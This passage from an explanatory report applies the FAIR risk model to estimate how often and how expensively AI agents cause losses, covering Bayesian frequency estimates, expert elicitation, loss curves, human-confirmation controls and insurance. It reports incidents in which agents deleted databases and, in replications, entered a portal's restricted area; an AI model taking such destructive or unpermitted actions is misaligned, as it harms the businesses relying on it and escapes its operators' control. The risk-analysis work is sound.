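The number of attempts depends on how often a threat agent (whoever or whatever might do the damage) comes into contact with something valuable, and how likely it is to act when it does. Susceptibility depends on whether an attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the defences. FAIR measures both as percentiles, so a defence at the 80th percentile should stop all but the most capable 20% of attackers.

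The FAIR Institute accepts estimates at any level and from any source of data, so a company with a good record of losses can estimate loss frequency directly instead of estimating every factor. The finer factors are useful when there are few losses to count, or when the company wants to know what a control would change.

The analyst has to define the loss precisely. The example company's estimate covers events in which an agent changes or deletes business data, no attacker is involved, and the company loses money. Leaks and hijackings need separate estimates.

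FAIR also lets analysts state a frequency as a probability, so one loss in 20 years becomes a 5% chance of a loss in the next 12 months. This shortcut only works for rare events. At two losses a year, the formula that converts survey shares into rates gives an 86% chance of at least one loss in a year.

### When there is no attacker

FAIR's definitions allow for accidents. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, a standard built on FAIR, gives the example of a technician who trips over a power cord. The trip is the threat event, and it becomes a loss only if the cord comes out.

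The finer factors fit accidents less well. For a rational threat agent, the probability of action depends on the expected gain, the effort and the risk of getting caught. None of these explains why an AI agent would delete the wrong records. The Open Group's example of artificially intelligent threat agents is malicious programs, which it describes as extensions of their human creators. The PocketOS agent doesn't fit that description, because nobody who built or used it wanted it to delete the database.

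An agent's capability is also a poor guide to how often it will cause losses. An intruder needs skill to get past a control, but a valid token may already let an agent through, and a more capable model might make fewer mistakes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) adds that FAIR and similar frameworks were designed for human-driven threats whose characteristics are fairly stable.

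The multiplication still works if the company redefines the factors.

| FAIR factor | With an attacker | Without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Contact frequency | How often an attacker can reach the agent, for instance with planted text | How many sessions contain a hazard, such as a blank field or a shared database |
| Probability of action | How often the attacker decides to try | How often the agent takes the harmful step when the hazard is present |
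| Susceptibility | How often the attack gets past the controls and causes a loss | How often the harmful step causes a loss because no permission check or approval stops it |

The Open Group notes that a company can observe susceptibility directly, as the share of threat events that become losses. A list of near misses is useful for this. If approvals and permission checks stopped 18 harmful actions in a year and two others caused losses, susceptibility is 2 in 20, or 10%. A company that logs every blocked action but misses some losses will overestimate how well its controls work. If two more losses had gone unnoticed, the true figure would be 4 in 22, or 18%.

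As long as the agents and their work stay similar, past accidents probably predict future accidents better than past attacks predict future attacks, because attackers change their methods to get around checks. An accidental cause, such as a blank field, doesn't adapt in this way.

### Choosing a unit of exposure

Next year's losses also depend on how much the agents do, so the company needs a unit of exposure. The table assumes two losses a year and an average per session of three irreversible tool calls, such as payments, emails and permanent deletions.

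| Unit | Exposure per year | Loss rate | When it suits | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 120 | 1 per 60 agents | Comparing companies in surveys; risks that exist even when an agent is idle, such as a forgotten credential | Some agents run hourly and others monthly |
| Sessions | 10,000 | 1 per 5,000 sessions | Hazards that agents meet during a task; comparison with tests of whole sessions | Sessions vary greatly in length |
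| Irreversible tool calls | 30,000 | 1 per 15,000 calls | Payments or emails that can each go wrong separately | One bad decision leads to many calls |

The choice of rate matters when the company's use of agents changes. If the same 120 agents do twice as much work next year, in twice as many sessions, the rate per agent still predicts two losses, while the other rates predict four. If a software update splits every session into two shorter ones without changing the work, only the rate per session wrongly predicts four losses.

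Irreversible tool calls are the countable events closest to the harm. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) score each action in a trace on several features and multiply the result by the action's irreversibility, so an action that only reads data scores zero. Leaving out irreversibility hurt their ranking of traces more than leaving out how far an action's effects could spread. However, their score can miss leaks, because an agent can expose a confidential file just by reading it and including its contents in a summary for the wrong person.

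Tool calls are a bad unit for the example company's deletions. Its agent chose a faulty rule once and then deleted 400 records in one call. Another agent might have deleted the same records in 400 calls, and counting calls would treat that single mistake as 400 chances of a loss.

Xu and colleagues argue for a narrower unit that combines the customer, the task and the trace, for agents with a defined role and limited permissions. They point out that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a financial workflow. That is a good reason not to apply one company's rate to another, but a company with two losses wouldn't learn much by dividing them among dozens of roles. The example company uses sessions as its unit, which match both its traces and the available test results.

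### From two losses to a yearly rate

The team starts with the range of loss rates it considered plausible before counting, called a prior. It then gives more weight to the rates that fit the year's records. The result is called a posterior.

For the prior, the team uses a gamma distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each yearly loss rate is. Two numbers determine the curve. Here, the first, called the shape, works like a number of losses, and the second, called the rate, works like a number of years of complete records. The team sets both to 1, as if it had already seen one loss in one complete year. The prior's mean is therefore one loss a year, with a 90% probability that the yearly loss rate is between one loss in 20 years and three losses a year.

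The team then allows for losses it missed. It believes it detects half of all losses, so a year of its records contains about as much information as half a year of complete records. The year therefore adds two losses and 0.5 years.

| | Losses (shape) | Years of complete records (rate) | Losses per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| This year's records | 2 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Posterior | 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

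The posterior mean is 3 / 1.5 = 2.0 losses a year, which equals the raw count only by coincidence. The records alone, corrected for missed losses, give a rate of four a year, and the prior lowers that to two. Without the correction, the year would count in full and the mean would be 3 / 2 = 1.5.

Under the posterior, there is a 90% chance that the true rate is between about 0.5 and 4.2 losses a year. To find the chance of no losses next year, the team averages over all the possible rates, which gives (1.5 / 2.5)³, or 22%. The chance of at least one loss is therefore 78%.

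That is lower than the 86% for a rate known to be exactly two, because the true rate may be well below two. The true rate may also be well above two, which raises the chance of five or more losses from 5% to about 10%. A company that uses only the average rate will therefore underestimate its risk of a year with many losses.

#### How much the prior matters

With only two losses, the prior has a large effect. The next table keeps the shape at 1 and changes the prior's mean.

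| Prior mean | Posterior mean | 90% interval | Chance of at least one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 a year | 0.7 | 0.2 to 1.4 | 45% |
| 1 a year | 2.0 | 0.5 to 4.2 | 78% |
| 4 a year | 4.0 | 1.1 to 8.4 | 92% |

The rate for incidents of any kind derived from the Cloud Security Alliance's survey fits the middle row, but the rate for costly incidents fits the top row, so the survey doesn't show which row is right. The team should choose its prior before it looks at its own count and show decision-makers the alternatives.

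The detection rate matters less here. The team could test it by planting ten harmless errors and counting how many of them staff report. If staff reported five, the true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. Over that range, the posterior mean varies only between 2.4 and 1.7. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than real ones.

#### Losses whose causes the company has fixed

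The team should count both losses when estimating next year's rate, even though the company has fixed their causes. The company didn't know about either hazard before it caused a loss, so the two losses are evidence of how often unknown hazards cause trouble. Excluding them would reduce the estimate to 1 / 1.5, or 0.7 a year, but fixing two hazards doesn't remove the rest. The team should lower the estimate only if a fix also covers other hazards. For example, the rule that stops a job when a required field is blank could protect other agents if the company applies it to them too.

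The calculation also assumes that losses occur independently. The team made this assumption more reasonable by treating both nights of deletions as one incident, but a faulty model update could still cause several losses at once.

### A cross-check from test results

The team can also estimate the frequency from the redefined FAIR factors. It assumes that one session in 1,000 contains a hazard, that an agent fails in 25% of those sessions, and that every failure causes a loss:

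10,000 sessions × 1/1,000 × 25% = 2.5 losses a year

The 25% is near the middle of the range that Wang and colleagues found for current models in their replications.

Nobody has measured what share of ordinary sessions contain a hazard. The replications can't provide this figure because the experimenters introduced the hazard themselves. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, notes that vulnerability databases don't track how often AI systems fail in ways such as inventing facts. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) proposes another method for estimating agent risk, but it relies on values assigned by experts and leaves measuring them in real deployments to future work.

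The result depends on the missing hazard rate. If one session in 100 contains a hazard, the company should expect 25 losses a year, but if one in 10,000 does, it should expect one loss every four years. The estimate of 2.5 losses a year is close to the earlier estimate of 2.0 only because the team assumed a convenient hazard rate.

The 25% failure rate is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues took their hazards from published incidents, which rarely include hazards that agents handled safely, so the average across all hazards is probably lower. The rate also varies widely between hazards. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the case of the Australian government portal, the models entered its restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions.

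Working backwards from the number of losses is more useful. With a 25% failure rate, 2.0 losses a year would require a hazard in eight sessions a year, or one in 1,250. The team can check this by searching its traces for blank required fields, tests connected to live databases and credentials in unrelated files. If it found ten such sessions in a year of traces, the 95% range from chance alone would be about 5 to 18 sessions a year, or 1.2 to 4.6 losses.

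This search only finds hazards that the team knows to look for. Hazards also aren't spread evenly across sessions. For example, if a project uses the same database for testing and live use, that hazard is present in every session on the project. Once the team finds a hazard like that, they should remove it instead of estimating how often it will cause a loss.

### How little a clean record proves

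Suppose a company runs a pilot of 1,000 sessions and has no incidents. If the true rate were 3 incidents per 1,000 sessions, the chance of that result would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. The company can therefore rule out rates above 3 per 1,000 with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out lower rates. If it runs 10,000 sessions a year, a rate of 3 per 1,000 would mean an average of 30 incidents a year.

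Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n sessions with no incident, the 95% upper limit is about 3 / n.

| Sessions with no incident | Upper limit per session | Upper limit per year, at 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

The example company would need 30,000 clean sessions, which would take three years, to show that it should expect no more than one incident a year. These limits also assume that the company would have detected every incident. If it detects only half, the limits double, and a clean pilot of 1,000 sessions is consistent with up to 60 incidents a year.

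The upper limit of 30 incidents a year is not a forecast and may be very unlikely. The company can get a forecast by combining the pilot results with its prior. With full detection, 1,000 clean sessions count as a tenth of a year with no losses, so the mean forecast falls from 1.0 to 1 / 1.1, or 0.91 losses a year. A successful pilot should therefore barely change the company's estimate of how often losses will occur. The pilot may deserve even less weight if staff watched the agents more closely than they will in normal use.

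### Asking experts

When nobody has measured a number, a company can ask people who know the systems to estimate it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a structured way to do this, called the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). For each question, each expert privately gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. The experts then discuss their reasons and answer again privately, and the organisers combine the second set of answers.

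Asking for the limits and the confidence separately is meant to reduce overconfidence. The discussion can reveal that people are answering different questions. Suppose the example company asks three employees how many of its 10,000 sessions contain a hazard.

| Employee | Lowest | Highest | Best guess | Confidence | Best guess after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database engineer | 1 | 20 | 5 | 80% | 5 |
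| Agent developer | 3 | 40 | 10 | 70% | 10 |
| Security analyst | 10 | 200 | 40 | 90% | 15 |

The discussion shows that the analyst counted every session in which an agent had more access than it needed, while the others counted only sessions in which ordinary work could lead to harm. Once they agree on a definition, their best guesses average 10 in 10,000, or one in 1,000, the same figure as in the cross-check. At a 25% failure rate, their individual guesses imply between 1.3 and 3.8 losses a year.

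The team shouldn't treat the three employees' guesses as independent support for its estimate of 2.0. All three knew about the year's two losses, and that probably influenced their guesses. Questioning them before they saw the count would have been better.

#### A study of AI-enabled cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used the protocol to estimate how much AI helps criminals carry out ransomware attacks on smaller companies. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited took part, each making about 50 estimates per round. Because the study concerns attackers who use AI, its figures can't be applied to accidents caused by a company's own agents, but it shows how expert estimates can go wrong.

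Experts whose best guess was far from the group's average should usually have given wider ranges, since the others had reason to disagree with them, but only some did. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability, and another gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, apparently ignoring that value.

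The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. That limit won't help much to narrow the range of estimates for a hazard rate, because one in 100 and one in 10,000 both look small but differ by a factor of 100.

Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, which could mean that they were too similar. Murray and colleagues advise against using the study's exact numbers for decisions.

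#### The lack of feedback

Experts get better at estimating when they find out how their earlier estimates turned out. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, but someone who estimates the chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe may never find out how good the estimate was. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, report that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on. Agreement among experts doesn't solve this problem, because they can all make the same mistake.

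This objection is serious for expert estimates of catastrophes, but weaker for an ordinary company, whose agents constantly produce small, countable events. The example company could ask its three employees each month to predict how many deletions reviewers will refuse and how many jobs will stop because of a blank field. If someone's 80% ranges contain the right answer only four times in ten, the team should widen that person's other ranges too. Someone who predicts refused deletions well may still estimate rare losses badly, but their record is better evidence of estimating skill than their job title.

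### Discounting old data

Companies often replace the models behind their agents, so a record of losses can quickly become outdated. Murray and colleagues warn in their study of cyberattacks that data more than a year old may no longer reflect current conditions. Their methodology paper adds that incident reports don't necessarily show how new models will behave.

A company can keep old data but give it less weight. Suppose the example company also had records from the previous year, when it found four losses in 10,000 sessions with an older model and the same 50% detection rate. At half weight, those records count as two losses and 0.25 years.

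| Weight given to the previous year | Losses (shape) | Years of complete records (rate) | Mean losses per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 7 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Half | 5 | 1.75 | 2.9 |
| None | 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

No study gives the right weight for old incidents, so the team has to judge how much has changed since they occurred. A new model is a stronger reason to discount old prompt injections than old accidents, because the choice of model matters more for prompt injections.

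Different parts of the estimate also go out of date at different speeds. The failure rate can change with every new model, but it is cheap to measure again. Wang and colleagues put the cost of rerunning their replications on a new model at $0.54 to $47. The hazard rate depends more on the company's own databases, credentials and permissions, so a new model doesn't make it obsolete, but a change to those systems might.

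A better model doesn't guarantee fewer losses, because a company may respond by giving its agents more work. If the failure rate in the cross-check fell from 25% to 15% while the number of sessions doubled to 20,000, the expected number of losses would rise from 2.5 to 3.0 a year.

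## Estimating the size of losses and choosing controls

The example company expects about 2.0 losses a year from agents that change or delete data with no attacker involved. To express that risk in money, its security team has to estimate what one loss costs. The team can then compare the yearly cost with the price of a control.

### The parts of a loss

The team starts with the agent that deleted 650 customer records. The amounts are invented.

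| Part of the loss | What it includes | Where the figure comes from | Cost of this incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Staff time, outside specialists, lawyers | Time sheets, invoices | $9,000 |
| Restoration | Recovering and checking data | Time sheets, backup log, cloud bill | $3,000 |
| Interrupted business | Profit on sales that never happened, overtime | Order system, outage log, profit margins | $14,000 |
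| Money sent away | Wrong payments that nobody returned | Payment ledger, bank statements | $0 |
| Liability | Compensation, service credits, settlements | Contracts, credit notes, legal claims file | $6,000 |
| Fines | Penalties from regulators | Legal department's correspondence | $0 |
| Lost customers | Future profit from clients who leave over the incident | Renewal records, exit interviews | Not yet known |

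The known costs come to $32,000. If one of the two affected clients brings in $90,000 of profit a year and leaves, the total rises to $122,000 in the first year. The team should therefore keep the record open until both clients have decided whether to renew. For interrupted business, it should count lost profit instead of lost revenue and leave out orders that were only delayed.

The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Cyber Risk Management Framework* (2025) separates primary losses, which an incident causes directly, from secondary losses, which arise when customers, regulators or other outsiders react to it. The last three rows of the table are secondary losses. They arrive late, and many incidents have none. In the PocketOS incident, for example, the disruption to car rental businesses would become PocketOS's own loss only if those businesses claimed compensation or left.

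The FAIR Institute's *An Introduction to the FAIR Materiality Assessment Model (FAIR-MAM)* (2023) gives a more detailed list of costs, in ten categories based on cyber insurance claims. Some categories assume an attacker. "Financial fraud", for example, covers the theft of money, but an agent that refunds the wrong customer has not stolen anything. The model also includes security improvements made after a breach. The example company leaves these out to avoid counting the price of a new control twice, as part of the loss and as the cost of preventing the next one.

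### Why an average breach cost is a poor stand-in

A team with only two losses may be tempted to use a published average, such as IBM's $4.99 million per breach. At 2.0 losses a year, the company's expected annual loss would then be about $10 million.

The breaches in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* involved between 2,960 and 113,620 records, so the example company's 650 records would have been too few to include even if someone had stolen them. No one stole them, so the company did not have to deal with stolen data or warn the people affected.

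A few very large losses can also pull an average far above the typical case. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) analysed publicly reported losses from 2015 to 2024 and found a median of $603,000 but a mean of $14 million. Losses varied by type of event, with the latest median at $3.2 million for ransomware and $6,900 for accidental disclosure and insider misuse. Cyentia Institute suggests that disclosure laws have brought many minor accidents into the public record.

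Published figures for accidents, which might seem a better match, differ widely. Ponemon Sullivan Report's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) puts the average cost of an incident caused by a negligent insider at $747,107, more than 100 times Cyentia's median. The higher figure is a mean, covers different events, and includes monitoring, some of which a company pays for even when nothing goes wrong.

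Losses also vary with company size. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), 0.7% of insurance claims from companies with revenue below $2 billion reached $5 million, compared with 24% of claims from larger ones.

No comparable data exists for agents. Xu and colleagues found no history of settled insurance claims for agent losses, so they collected 31 publicly reported losses from related fields as a rough guide to scale. The amounts range from $812, which Air Canada paid after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares, to $2.3 billion for a cyberattack on the payment company Change Healthcare. That range is too wide for the example company to estimate what its next deletion might cost.

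### From two expert limits to an average loss

The team therefore asks people who know the company's systems, contracts and finances to estimate the size of losses. They expect 90% of losses to fall between $20,000 and $2 million, with 5% smaller and 5% larger.

To turn the range into an average, the team needs a curve that shows how likely each loss size is. It chooses a lognormal curve, which has many moderate losses, a few very large ones and none below zero. The curve is symmetrical when measured by multiplication, so the median is ten times the lower limit and one-tenth of the upper limit:

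median = √($20,000 × $2,000,000) = $200,000

The spread of the curve, written σ, is the natural logarithm of that factor of ten divided by 1.645, the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve to its 95th percentile:

σ = ln(10) / 1.645 ≈ 1.40

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) ≈ $200,000 × 2.66 ≈ $533,000

At 2.0 losses a year, the expected annual loss is about $1.07 million. Using the median loss instead of the mean would give $400,000, which is too low because the median doesn't reflect how much the rare large losses add. On this curve, the 5% of losses above $2 million account for about 40% of the average.

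The upper limit therefore affects the mean much more than the lower one does. If the experts had set the upper limit at $4 million, the mean would have nearly doubled, to $1.03 million. Doubling the lower limit to $40,000 would have raised the mean by only about 8%.

To check the upper limit, the team can look for the most expensive action that each agent's permissions allow, such as deleting the largest database with no tested backup. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system do as much damage as possible. This testing suits hijackings especially well, but it can also reveal actions an agent could take by mistake.

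The lognormal shape is also an assumption. A lognormal curve fitted to Cyentia's median and 95th percentile ($32 million) has a mean of about $11 million, while the actual mean was $14 million. The curve roughly fits those losses but understates the most extreme ones. Cyentia also found a separate cluster of small losses, mostly from accidental disclosures. If the example company finds a similar pattern in its records, it should use separate curves for small corrections and serious incidents.

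### The chance of a very large loss

To see how bad a single year could be, the team builds a loss exceedance table.

It can calculate the figures for the year's largest single loss directly. Let q be the chance that one loss exceeds a given amount. If the company has r losses a year, it has r × q losses above that amount on average, and the chance of having none is e^(−rq). The true r is uncertain, so the team averages over the range from its frequency estimate, which counted as three losses in 1.5 years of complete records. The result is:

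chance of at least one loss above the amount = 1 − (1.5 / (1.5 + q))³

For $1 million, q is 12.5%, and the formula gives about 21%.

| Amount | One loss exceeds it (q) | Year's largest loss exceeds it | Year's total exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 69% | 68% | 69% |
| $500,000 | 26% | 38% | 46% |
| $1 million | 13% | 21% | 30% |
| $2 million | 5% | 9% | 15% |
| $5 million | 1% | 2% | 4% |

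The last column is higher because several smaller losses can add up. Two losses of $600,000 exceed $1 million together, although neither does alone. No simple formula gives the probabilities for a sum of lognormal losses, so a team would normally use Monte Carlo simulation:

1. Draw a yearly loss rate from the range of plausible rates.
2. Draw the number of losses for one year at that rate.
3. Draw a size for each loss from the lognormal curve and add them up.
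4. Repeat this for 100,000 imaginary years and count the share above each amount.

The company can calculate the average loss and the chance of one large loss without a simulation, but it needs one to decide how much money to set aside for a whole year or to account for losses that tend to happen together. The table assumes that losses are independent, as the frequency estimate does, so it understates the risk of a very bad year if several agents could fail together.

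The $400,000 figure can seem right because the total is below roughly that amount in about half of the imaginary years. A manager who has seen a few ordinary years might reasonably think that $1.07 million is far too high, but that figure is an average that includes the occasional year with losses of several million.

### Whether a confirmation step pays for itself

The company is considering a rule that a person must confirm every irreversible tool call. Its agents make about 30,000 such calls a year. If each confirmation takes ten minutes of staff time at $50 an hour, the rule would cost $250,000 a year. The team assumes the rule would prevent 40% of losses.

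On average, the rule would save 40% of $1.07 million, or about $426,000 a year, which is $176,000 more than it costs. If the team had mistakenly used the median loss, the estimated saving would have been only $160,000, less than the cost of the rule, and the company would have rejected it.

The frequency estimate is uncertain, however, with a 90% range from 0.545 to about 4.2 losses a year. At the low end, the rule saves about $116,000, which is less than it costs. At the high end, it saves about $894,000. The rule breaks even at 1.17 losses a year, and the team's estimate implies a 74% chance that the true rate is higher.

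#### Confirming only some actions

Xu and colleagues apply the same comparison to individual actions, so a review is worthwhile when the loss it is expected to avoid is at least as large as its cost. The example company's average irreversible call carries about $36 of expected loss. Confirming the call costs $8.33 and avoids about $14 of that loss. But calls vary widely. A $20 refund rarely justifies ten minutes of somebody's time, while deleting a client's records may justify an hour.

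Xu and colleagues tested selective review on 1,000 recorded sessions of coding agents. When they chose sessions by what the agent did and what the customer could lose, they needed to review 18.8% of them, while a panel of AI reviewers had to flag 51.3% to reduce extreme losses by the same amount. The losses came from a model rather than real claims, so the result supports selective review but does not show how much money it would save.

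Suppose the example company confirms only the riskiest fifth of its calls, for $50,000 a year, and still prevents 30% of losses. It would save about $320,000, or $270,000 after costs. Even at the low end of the frequency range, it would save $87,000, which is more than the $50,000 cost. Confirming the remaining calls would cost another $200,000 and save only about $107,000 more.

#### Testing whether the control works

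The 40% and 30% are guesses. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, says no large, long-term studies have yet compared incident rates under technically specific control frameworks with those under broader ones (Help Net Security, *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*).

The company can test its reviewers by planting harmful requests among the real ones and preventing any that they approve from running. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes crediting a control with either its planned effect or the lower limit supported by live tests, whichever is smaller. If reviewers stop 20 of 50 planted requests, the measured rate is 40%, but the 95% lower limit is about 28%. At that lower rate, the full rule would save about $302,000, which still covers its cost. If they stop four of ten, the measured rate is also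 40%, but the lower limit is 15%. The rule would then save only $160,000, so the company would need more tests.

A control can also work in a pilot and fail when volume grows. In an invented example by Srivastava, an agent handles 300 refunds a day, 1% of them are unsafe, and each unsafe refund that gets through costs $200. Without review, losses would be $219,000 a year, below the company's limit of $300,000. The company then plans to handle 1,644 refunds a day, which would raise unreviewed losses to $1.2 million a year. Its staff can check 600 refunds a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see. At the new volume, they would check only about a third of the refunds and catch 31% of the unsafe ones, leaving losses of about $828,000 a year, well above the limit.

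#### Making each loss smaller

Some controls, such as Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, reduce the cost of incidents rather than their number. Halving the cost of every loss reduces the example company's average annual loss as much as halving the number of losses, but it does more to prevent very bad years. It cuts the chance of a single loss above $5 million from about 2% to 0.5%, while halving the number of losses cuts it only to about 1%.

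These calculations don't show whether the company should use agents at all. To address that question, *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (Huwyler, 2025) subtracts the expected losses with AI from the expected losses of the process it replaced. If employees doing the same work used to make mistakes costing $300,000 a year, the agents add about $770,000 a year in losses, which the company can compare with the money the agents save.

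### When better data is worth paying for

Several reasonable changes to the assumptions would reverse the decision on the full confirmation rule. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Average yearly saving | Covers the $250,000 cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $426,000 | Yes |
| The team starts from 0.25 losses a year instead of 1 | $142,000 | No |
| 95% of losses are below $1 million instead of $2 million | $229,000 | No |
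| 95% of losses are below $4 million | $828,000 | Yes |
| The rule prevents 28% of losses instead of 40% | $302,000 | Yes |
| The rule prevents 15% of losses | $160,000 | No |

The second row changes only the prior for the loss frequency, and that choice alone can decide whether the rule appears to pay.

More data would narrow these ranges, but it is worth paying for only if it could change what the company does. An analyst can estimate the most it could be worth by assuming the company learns the true loss frequency before deciding. For the $250,000 rule, the company would avoid a bad purchase whenever the true rate was below 1.17. Averaged over the plausible rates, avoiding that mistake is worth about $21,000 for a one-year decision. Srivastava uses the same measure, called the expected value of perfect information, as an upper limit on the value of an experiment's results.

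The ceiling depends heavily on the price of the control. In each row below, the rule still prevents 40% of losses.

| Yearly cost of the rule | Average saving after cost | Most that knowing the frequency could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $376,000 | Under $100 |
| $250,000 | $176,000 | $21,000 |
| $426,000 | $0 | $95,000 |
| $1 million | −$574,000 | $5,000 |

If the rule costs $50,000, the company should buy it at almost any plausible frequency, so knowing the exact frequency would hardly help. If it costs $1 million, the company should almost certainly refuse. A better estimate of the frequency is most useful when the rule costs $426,000, because buying and refusing then look equally good and a small change in the estimate would determine which to choose.

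For the $250,000 rule, a $10,000 search of last year's traces for hazards might be worthwhile, but a $50,000 study of frequency alone would not be. The team would have to calculate separately the value of better data on loss size or on the reviewers' performance. The same data could also inform other decisions, which would justify spending more.

### Severity scores and rankings

Many security teams rank their agents or score each risk instead of estimating losses in money. Help Net Security recommends ranking agents by "blast radius", meaning how far the damage could spread if an agent failed or someone misused it. The factors include what the agent can change, how sensitive its data is, whether outsiders can reach it, how long its credentials last and whether it has an owner. A team can rank its agents from its inventory, without loss data. It can use the ranking to decide which agents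 to examine first, but not whether fixing the top one is worth $250,000.

Scores from 0 to 10 have the same limitation. OWASP's scoring system for agents starts with the technical severity of a software flaw and adds points for features such as autonomy, memory and access to tools. In one example, an agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session. This flaw scores 8.7, and the agent's features raise the score to 9.7. Strong safeguards can reduce a score by at most a third, in this case to 6.5.

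OWASP warns users not to average the scores, because a one-point difference doesn't represent the same financial loss at different places on the scale. For the same reason, users can't add the scores and treat two agents that score 5 as posing the same risk as one that scores 10. They also can't convert a drop from 9.7 to 6.5 into a dollar amount to compare with the cost of the safeguards. The formula also leaves out how often an agent runs, so an agent that runs once a year can get the same score as one that runs every hour.

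Scores from different systems aren't interchangeable either. PointGuard AI (2026), a security company, rates published incidents from 0 to 10 using business impact, ease of exploitation and other factors. Its scale doesn't measure the same thing as OWASP's, so a 7 on one isn't equivalent to a 7 on the other.

Scores and rankings are still useful because they are quick. The example company could rank all 120 agents, fix obvious problems such as forgotten credentials straight away, and do the money calculation only for expensive controls. As Srivastava points out, a risk tier can't show whether a control is large enough.

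### The objection that the figures are guesswork

*Modelling cyber risk*, an article on Risk.net, reports that critics of FAIR, the risk model behind the example company's calculations, consider its results guesswork. The example supports this criticism, because the company's $426,000 saving depends on two recorded losses, a guess about how many it missed, a range supplied by experts and an untested control. Readers may forget these weaknesses once the figure appears in a budget request. Someone who wants the control could also raise the upper limit of the range until the estimated saving justifies buying it.

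Scores and rankings depend on guesses, just as money estimates do. Anyone who ranks the finance agent above the customer-data agent has judged how likely and how costly its failures are. A money estimate shows those judgements separately, so a finance director can challenge the $2 million limit without rejecting the rest. The company can also compare the estimate with later losses, though it may need several years of them to find an error.

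This reply only partly answers the objection. Showing a range doesn't help if the range is wrong, and experts can't give a reliable range for a kind of loss none of them has seen. The company can limit the damage by agreeing on its assumptions before it calculates the result, and by rounding the figures it publishes. When reasonable assumptions lead to opposite decisions, as they do for the full confirmation rule, the company should say so in its report to the board.

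### A one-page report for the board

Board members need to know how much the company could lose and what they have to decide. Lefler's *Bayesian Cybersecurity Loss Forecasting* recommends replacing statements such as "ransomware risk is high" with the probability that a year's losses will exceed a stated amount. The example company's report does this and lists the weakest assumptions on the same page.

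| Agent errors that change or delete business data | |
|---|---|
| **Decision needed** | Whether to require a person to confirm agents' irreversible actions |
| **Expected losses** | About $1.1 million a year on average; below $400,000 in about half of years |
| **Bad year** | 30% chance of losing more than $1 million in total; 5% chance of losing more than about $4 million |
| **Ranges used** | 0.5 to 4.2 losses a year; $20,000 to $2 million for most losses |
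| **Confirming every action** | Costs $250,000 and saves about $430,000 on average, but between $120,000 and $890,000 depending on how often losses occur |
| **Confirming the riskiest fifth** | Costs $50,000 and saves about $320,000 if it prevents 30% of losses |
| **Main assumptions** | We notice half of all losses; next year's agents do similar work; losses are independent; reviewers catch as many errors as we expect |
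| **Not included** | Data leaks, hijacked agents, and any agents we have not found |
| **Missing data** | How often agents meet hazards; how many errors reviewers catch; what the largest possible deletion would cost; whether affected clients will renew |
| **Recommendation** | Confirm the riskiest fifth now and test reviewers with 50 planted errors. Decide on the remaining actions in six months |
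| **What would change our minds** | Reviewers stop very few planted errors, or a review of permissions shows that one mistake could cost much more than $2 million |

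## Insuring agent losses without claims data

Some risk will remain whatever the example company's board decides about confirmations, and the company could pay an insurer to take part of it. Insurers matter even to companies that never buy a policy, because they use incidents to set prices. If an insurer charges one company three times as much as another for the same cover, it has estimated the difference in their risk in money.

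Insurers' claims files would probably be the best data on agent losses if they held enough agent cases. A settled claim shows what a loss cost, after someone with a reason to dispute the amount has checked it. The insurer also knows how many customers made no claim, which public registers can't show.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes how, after malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American anaesthetists' professional society and insurers began pooling closed claims to learn what had gone wrong. Insurers later cut premiums by 15% to 25% for anaesthetists who adopted the resulting safety practices. Deaths fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, though other medical advances probably helped too.

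Nobody has a comparable file for agents. In March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk was in policies that don't mention AI, known as silent cover. One insurer may therefore file a deleted database under cyber and another under professional liability, without either recording that an agent deleted it. US law lets insurers pool claims data, but they often keep it to themselves for a pricing advantage. Claims files also miss small losses. With a $50,000 deductible, the example company would have no reason to claim for its deleted customer records, which have cost $32,000 so far.

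### Policies written for intruders

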